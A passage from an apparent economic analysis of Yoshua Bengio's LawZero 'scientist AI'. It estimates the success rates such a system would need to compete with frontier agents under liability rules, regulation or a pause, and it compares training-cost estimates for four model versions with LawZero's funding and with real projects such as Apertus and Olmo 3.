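If a liability rule makes the customer pay for all the harm, the saving rises to $9 and the required success rate falls to 74%. The result would be about the same if the rule made the developer pay, because the developer would add the expected cost to its price.

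| Situation | Success rate needed without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, both systems cost $1 | 82.1% | 74.0% |
| One attempt, safer system is free | 81.1% | 73.0% |
| One attempt, safer system costs $5 | 86.1% | 78.0% |
| Repeated attempts, a person checks each one for $10 | 76.8% | 47.4% |
| Repeated attempts, a program checks each one for free | 45.7% | 15.1% |

A system with a 68% success rate would lose to the frontier agent in every one-attempt case, even if it were free and the law made customers pay for every accident. To win with one attempt at the same price, it would have to save the customer $15 in accident costs per task. That means causing about one fewer $100,000 accident per 6,700 tasks than the frontier agent, assuming the customer pays the full cost of accidents.

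Price matters much more for low-value tasks. If a task is worth $2 and accidents aren't a concern, a system that costs 10 cents needs to succeed only 38% of the time to beat a frontier agent that costs $1. This helps explain why open-weight models have a large share of usage but earn little of the revenue.

The table's last two rows apply to customers who can check a result and try again. A system with success rate *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so these customers compare systems by total cost per attempt divided by *p*. At 68%, the safer system needs 1.47 attempts per finished task and the frontier agent needs 1.20, a small difference if each attempt is cheap. But PitchBook warns that this calculation makes weaker models look better than they are, because a model that misinterprets a task is likely to misinterpret it again. The required success rates are therefore higher than the last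 two rows show, especially for difficult tasks.

### Customers who already pay for accidents

Some customers would bear the losses from an accident even without a new law. Wiblin suggested that banks and the military might buy a less capable but more reliable system, and Bengio agreed that early versions of scientist AI would probably go to them.

Suppose a bank gives an AI system a task worth $100, and an accident would cost the bank $500,000. At the same accident rates, the frontier agent's expected harm is $50 per task, which reduces its net value to $32. A person who charges $60 and succeeds 95% of the time, with no serious accidents, has a net value of $35. The bank would keep the person, and scientist AI would have to succeed more than 41% of the time to replace them. In such jobs, scientist AI might therefore compete with people rather than with agents.

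This reply is sound for some high-risk work, but the frontier agent can also become safer. If a guardrail prevented 80% of the agent's accidents in the original $100 task, its expected harm would fall from $10 to $2. Under the liability rule, scientist AI would then need a success rate of 82% instead of 74%, ignoring the cost of the guardrail. Liability might therefore lead customers to add guardrails to their existing agents rather than replace them.

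Liability also works poorly for the worst accidents, because a bankrupt company can't pay for all the harm it has done. So neither the customer nor the developer would have to account for the full harm of a catastrophe when choosing an AI system, even though preventing catastrophes is the main reason for building scientist AI.

### When a one-year lag matters most

The effect of a one-year lag depends on how much agents improve in a year. The success rate tends to follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises, so the log-odds of success are a convenient measure of progress. The table assumes that the frontier agent now succeeds 83% of the time.

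| Yearly rise in the log-odds of success | Success rate of a system one year behind |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 40% |

Under the liability rule, the system needs 74% to win a customer who makes one attempt, so it can be a year behind and still win that customer only if progress is slow. If progress doubles in speed, being six months behind is as bad as being a year behind was before. By Epoch AI's measure, progress almost doubled in speed in 2024.

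A lag matters much less on tasks that have become easy. If the frontier agent succeeds 99% of the time, a system one year behind succeeds 97% of the time if the log-odds of success rise by one a year, and 93% if they rise by two. Progress therefore keeps increasing the number of tasks that a follower can do well enough. But by then customers may be paying more for harder tasks, on which the follower would still be behind.

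Customers also adopt new models quickly. On Vercel's service, 81% of the tokens in July 2026 went to models that hadn't been available there six months earlier. A system a year behind would have to compete with models at least one generation newer. But customers who switch so easily could also switch to scientist AI as soon as it was good enough.

Aubakirova and colleagues found some evidence that being first gives a model a lasting advantage. About 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month, a much larger share than of later users. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these models were the first to solve some of their users' problems, and that the users then built their software around them. A later competitor would have to persuade such customers to rebuild software that already works. But the advantage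 is limited, because most of these early users had also stopped using the model by the fifth month.

### What regulation or a pause would change

Regulation could remove scientist AI's strongest competitors. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies putting safety first today risk falling out of the race because their competitors won't wait. He thinks governments would find it easier to regulate if a safe and capable alternative existed. They could then require every developer to show independent scientists that its system is safe.

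If frontier agents failed such a test and scientist AI passed, customers would choose between scientist AI and a person. For the original $100 task, a person who charges $60 and succeeds 95% of the time leaves the customer $35 ahead on average. Scientist AI would cost $1 to run and $1 in expected harm, so it would need to succeed more than 37% of the time, half the rate required under the liability rule. A weaker rule that banned agents only from certain jobs, such as moving money or running power stations, would lower the required rate only in those jobs.

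During an agreed pause in AI development, customers could keep using existing agents, so the required success rate would stay where it was when the pause began. Scientist AI could then catch up. If it were a year behind and improved as fast as the leaders had before the pause, that would take about a year.

This works only if the pause covers ordinary agents and exempts scientist AI. A limit on the size of all training runs would also apply to the large run that Bengio says an agentic scientist AI needs. A limit on pretraining alone could make things worse, because Kaplan expects companies to respond with more reinforcement learning, which scientist AI can use only in restricted forms.

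A short interruption probably wouldn't change what customers want. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after its release, because of a US export-control order. When access resumed on July 1, daily use on Vercel's service returned almost exactly to its earlier level, and nine in ten of the teams that used the model in July were new to it. Customers would return to frontier agents after a pause unless it lasted long enough for scientist AI to reach the required success rate.

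Governments could also buy scientist AI. Bengio would like a coalition of countries to fund the most advanced AI systems jointly, with rules against using them to dominate others. Wiblin suggested that Canada, Britain, the European Union and Australia might do better with a new kind of AI than by copying the leading companies. Such a coalition could choose scientist AI for public services even if the system finished fewer tasks than a commercial agent, because governments have reason to count harm to the public that a private buyer would ignore. In the $100 example, a government that counted all the harm would accept a success rate of 74% without a liability rule.

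## What would each version of scientist AI cost, and what do present budgets cover?

LawZero has at most about US$250 million in known funding. That should pay for a fine-tuned guardrail, a small model trained from scratch and possibly a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. It wouldn't pay for a scientist AI trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would probably cost several billion dollars, even though renting the chips for one ordinary run of that size might cost only $139 million.

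### What LawZero has to spend

LawZero started with US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic. LawZero (2025) then announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. By April 2026 it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that negotiations with governments would soon bring the total into the hundreds of millions.

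In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million (about US$214 million) in funding from Canada and Germany. The money will go toward more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada with the data-center companies Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). The two countries had agreed in February to cooperate on AI research and secure computing, as the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) reports.

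LawZero hasn't said how much computing Nvidia donated. A thousand H100s for a year would be worth $17.5 million at $2 an hour each, so even a fairly small donation could support many experiments.

Bengio thinks hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept. He hopes the results will persuade others to provide the "billions" he thinks a full-scale model trained from scratch would need. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. LawZero's entire funding would cover less than two days of that spending.

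### The rent for one run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, an ordinary run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 69 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $139 million.

The $2 price is now near the bottom of the market. IntuitionLabs, a software company, found prices of $1.99 to $6.79 per chip-hour at specialist providers in September 2026, and $6.88 to $14.24 at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing, lists median August prices of $3.38 for the H100 and $6.22 for the newer B200, which does about 2.25 times as many operations per second. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a paper on automated AI research, used Amazon's B200 price of $14.21 to calculate costs.

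| Chip and price | Chip-hours | Rent for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2 | 69 million | $139 million |
| H100 at the August median of $3.38 | 69 million | $235 million |
| B200 at the August median of $6.22 | 31 million | $192 million |
| B200 at Amazon's price of $14.21 | 31 million | $439 million |

Waiting for cheaper chips may not help. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median price of the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because better chips entered the group. Akash expects newer chips to cost 10–20% more in 2027, though it has an interest in persuading customers to book early.

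A developer would need about 32,000 H100s to finish the run in 90 days, and few providers would rent out that many by the hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs, and the firm tracks contracts of up to five years. If the owner insisted on a one-year contract, 32,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $560 million. The final run would use only a quarter of that time, but the developer could use the rest for experiments.

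### Assumptions for four versions

The four versions are a guardrail fine-tuned from an open-weight model with 49 billion active parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, and a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The guardrail trains on 100 billion tokens in the low estimate and a trillion in the high one. The estimates assume 50 trillion tokens of text for the largest model.

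| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in training compute from the Explainer | 2 times | 5 times |
| Share of the chips' peak speed | 40% | 20% |
| Price of an H100 for an hour | $2 | $3.40 |
| All research computing, compared with the final run (from scratch) | 3 times | 6 times |
| The same for fine-tuning | 10 times | 10 times |
| Rewriting the data | Small model adds short tags | Large model rewrites everything |
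| Cost of one employee for a year | $89,000 | $179,000 |

The figures for experiments come mainly from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which adds up the computing used to develop the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. The final runs took 1.49 million H100-hours. Experiments, failed runs and other development took another 6.85 million, so the total was 5.6 times what the final runs used.

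The ratio varied a lot between stages. In pretraining, development took 68.5% of the computing, so the total was 3.2 times the final run. In every stage of post-training, development took more than 91%, so the total was at least 11 times the final run. Developers evidently make more attempts when each run takes less computing. A fine-tuned scientist AI would therefore need a larger budget for experiments, relative to its final run, than one trained from scratch.

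The total for a model trained from scratch could be more than six times the final run. The shares that Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI imply totals of about 4, 8 and 10 times the final runs. But those companies were also developing other products, and a developer that had already tested its method on smaller models might need fewer experiments for a large one.

The 20% utilization in the high estimate is realistic for a less experienced team. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a small open model that took about 250,000 chip-hours, mostly on older A100s, and cost roughly €500,000. It used 5.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about 20% of what those chips could have done in that time at peak speed.

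The Explainer could lower utilization further because it has to write new statements during training. Olmo 3 had a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where one group of chips wrote answers and another adjusted the model. According to Morrison and colleagues, the second group sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for text. If the Predictor's chips often had to wait for the Explainer, LawZero would pay for many idle hours.

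Data rewriting is affordable only if LawZero runs its own labeling model. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol. At those prices, rewriting 15 trillion tokens would cost $180 million, far more than training the 8-billion-parameter model.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes a cheaper method. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated about 133 million tokens of training examples for small helper models, which then produced the full corpus in 6,145 H100-hours. That is about $12,000 at $2 an hour, though LawZero would have far more text to process. Development work on the corpus brought the total to 16,044 H100-hours, so a new labeling system needs compute for its own experiments too.

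The staff numbers are guesses of 20 to 80 person-years for the guardrail, 40 to 120 for the small model, 100 to 400 for the V3-scale model and 400 to 1,000 for the largest. The cost per person, including benefits and payroll taxes, corresponds to the two lower pay levels considered earlier.

### What the four versions would cost

The first table covers only the final training run, including the Explainer.

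| Version | Operations without the Explainer | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guardrail | 2.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 41,000 to 2 million | $82,000 to $6.9 million |
| 8 billion parameters, from scratch | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 million to 5 million | $2 million to $17 million |
| V3 scale | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 million to 23 million | $9.2 million to $78 million |
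| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> | 139 million to 694 million | $278 million to $2.4 billion |

The second table adds everything else. The middle estimate is the geometric mean of the low and high totals, so the ratio of the middle to the low is the same as the ratio of the high to the middle.

| Version | Computing, with experiments | Data rewriting | Staff | Total | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
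| Fine-tuned guardrail | $0.8–69 million | Up to $0.9 million | $1.8–14 million | $2.6–85 million | $15 million |
| 8 billion parameters, from scratch | $6–102 million | $0.4–14 million | $3.6–21 million | $10–137 million | $37 million |
| V3 scale | $28–467 million | $0.4–14 million | $9–71 million | $37–553 million | $143 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | $0.8–14.2 billion | $1–46 million | $36–179 million | $0.9–14.4 billion | $3.5 billion |

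The high totals are unlikely because they would require everything to go badly at once. The totals exclude the cost of running a finished model, which could be large for a widely used guardrail.

In the last row, an ordinary run costs $139 million in rent. The Explainer doubles that to $278 million, and experiments triple the total to $833 million. Under the pessimistic assumptions, the ordinary run costs $472 million because the chips are slower and more expensive. The Explainer raises this to $2.4 billion, and experiments raise it to about $14 billion. Bengio's "billions" therefore seems a reasonable description of the cost of the whole project, but not of the final run alone.

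The cost of the fine-tuned guardrail depends most on the amount of training text. Increasing it from 100 billion tokens to a trillion would raise the low total from $2.6 million to about $10 million. Staff costs make up more than two-thirds of the $2.6 million, so below a certain amount of text, cheaper training would save very little.

The totals for all three models trained from scratch depend most on how much the Explainer multiplies the cost of training. If it multiplied that cost by five instead of two, the low total would rise from $10 million to $19 million for the small model, from $37 million to $78 million for the V3-scale model, and from $0.9 billion to $2.1 billion for the largest. If an equally large Explainer made training 12 times as expensive, the largest model would cost at least $5 billion. LawZero can measure the Explainer's cost cheaply in small runs before it commits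 to a large one.

### How the estimates compare with real projects

Several organizations outside the leading companies have trained general models from scratch and published enough cost data to test these estimates. Their experience suggests the low estimates are too optimistic.

Apertus is the closest match in compute to the V3-scale version. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing center CSCS released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that the larger model took 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. The low estimate for the V3-scale scientist AI is almost exactly the same, because it includes the Explainer, which doubles the compute.

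The main Apertus run used about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime, compared with 4.6 million in the low estimate. Its developers say a realistic schedule would be 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the rent would be $18 million instead of the estimate's $9.2 million. The developers published no price because they trained the model on a public supercomputer.

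*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which describes the new version released in October 2026, reports that each chip processed about 5,474 tokens a second in the first stage of further pretraining. At that speed, the small 8-billion-parameter model would need about 760,000 chip-hours to train on 15 trillion tokens, about 50% more than the 500,000 in the low estimate before adding the Explainer.

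Neither version of Apertus was close to the frontier. The 70-billion-parameter model came out a month after GPT-5 and used about a tenth of its estimated training compute. Apertus 1.5's smaller model outperforms comparable fully open models on tests of knowledge and following instructions. A fully open model comes with its data and training code as well as its weights. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, which trail the best closed models. Apertus is also trained only on openly available data, excluding text that website owners have asked not to be used, even if the pages were collected before the request.

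The report on Apertus 1.5 lists a core team of 23 people and three leaders, although dozens of others contributed. LawZero already has about 40 staff and probably doesn't need 200 to train a model of this kind.

Olmo 3 had a smaller budget. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that making the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the final tests. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, converts this to about 1.38 million chip-hours and $2.75 million. The model's 6.1 trillion training tokens imply about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a fiftieth of GPT-5's estimated total. The updated Olmo 3.1 was the best fully open reasoning model of its size, but it wasn't competitive with the best closed models.

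All the H100 time that Morrison and colleagues counted for Olmo 3 would cost $16.7 million at $2 an hour. That total excludes the 4.87 million hours Olmo 3 used on AMD chips to generate training data. The H100 time covers two models, one of them with 7 billion parameters, and together they took roughly as many operations as the small scientist AI in the low estimate, including its Explainer. That estimate allows only $6 million for computing. Some of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which scientist AI would use less, but $6 million still looks too low for a team developing a new training method.

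Ai2's next release was further from the frontier. *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, presents five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, intended for studying how models learn with modest computing. LawZero could use models like these as a baseline for its smallest experiments.

The fine-tuned version also has a real example in SEA-LION, a project that adapted Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model to Southeast Asian languages. *Buy versus Build* lists about 76,000 chip-hours for the project, which used 200 billion tokens for further pretraining and millions of examples to teach the model to follow instructions. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would have cost about $150,000. At the same speed, the low-estimate guardrail run would take about 53,000 chip-hours instead of 41,000, so the lower figure is only slightly optimistic.

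Z.ai, a Chinese company listed in Hong Kong, has stayed much closer to the frontier. It reported spending $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025. Denain and Wu note that this understates the total because it covers only fees paid to outside computing providers, not equipment that Z.ai owned or leased. Its GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Z.ai may well have spent more to reach that point, since its earlier accounts don't cover GLM-5.3. Even at the earlier rate, a year of Z.ai's research computing would use up almost all of LawZero's funding.

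### What the present money covers

At the middle estimates, LawZero could build the first three versions for about $195 million. The true cost might be lower, because experiments on the small model would also help with the larger one.

But the staff costs in these estimates cover only people working on each model. If LawZero grew steadily from 40 people to 200 in two years and then stayed at that size, it would pay for 820 person-years over five years, which would cost $73–146 million at the rates assumed here. That would leave about $104–177 million of its $250 million for computing and data. The first three versions would need about $150 million at their middle estimates, so LawZero could afford all three only if it paid modestly or stayed smaller.

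The guardrail and the small model are much safer plans. At the middle estimates, computing and data for both would cost about $35 million, though the real projects are a reason to budget for more than the low estimates. At the high estimates, the two would cost $222 million including staff, which would use up most of LawZero's money but still produce the proof of concept Bengio wants.

LawZero cannot afford the largest version even at the low estimate of $870 million, which is three and a half times its funding. But an unusual approach to AI can attract that much money. In March 2026, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun raised $1.03 billion for the Paris start-up AMI, as Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports. AMI, then less than three months old, is developing a different kind of world model, meant to deal with the physical world better than products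 such as ChatGPT.

AMI's investors, who include Nvidia and Samsung, received shares in a company valued at $3.5 billion before their investment. LawZero has no shares to sell, so it would need governments, donors or an AI company to pay for the largest version.

LawZero could also wait for training to become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year and staff costs stay the same, a scientist AI as capable as today's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation version would cost about $650 million after one year of waiting and less than $200 million after two. If the compute needed falls only twofold a year, the model would still cost more than $900 million after two years. By then, it would also be competing with the frontier models released in the meantime.
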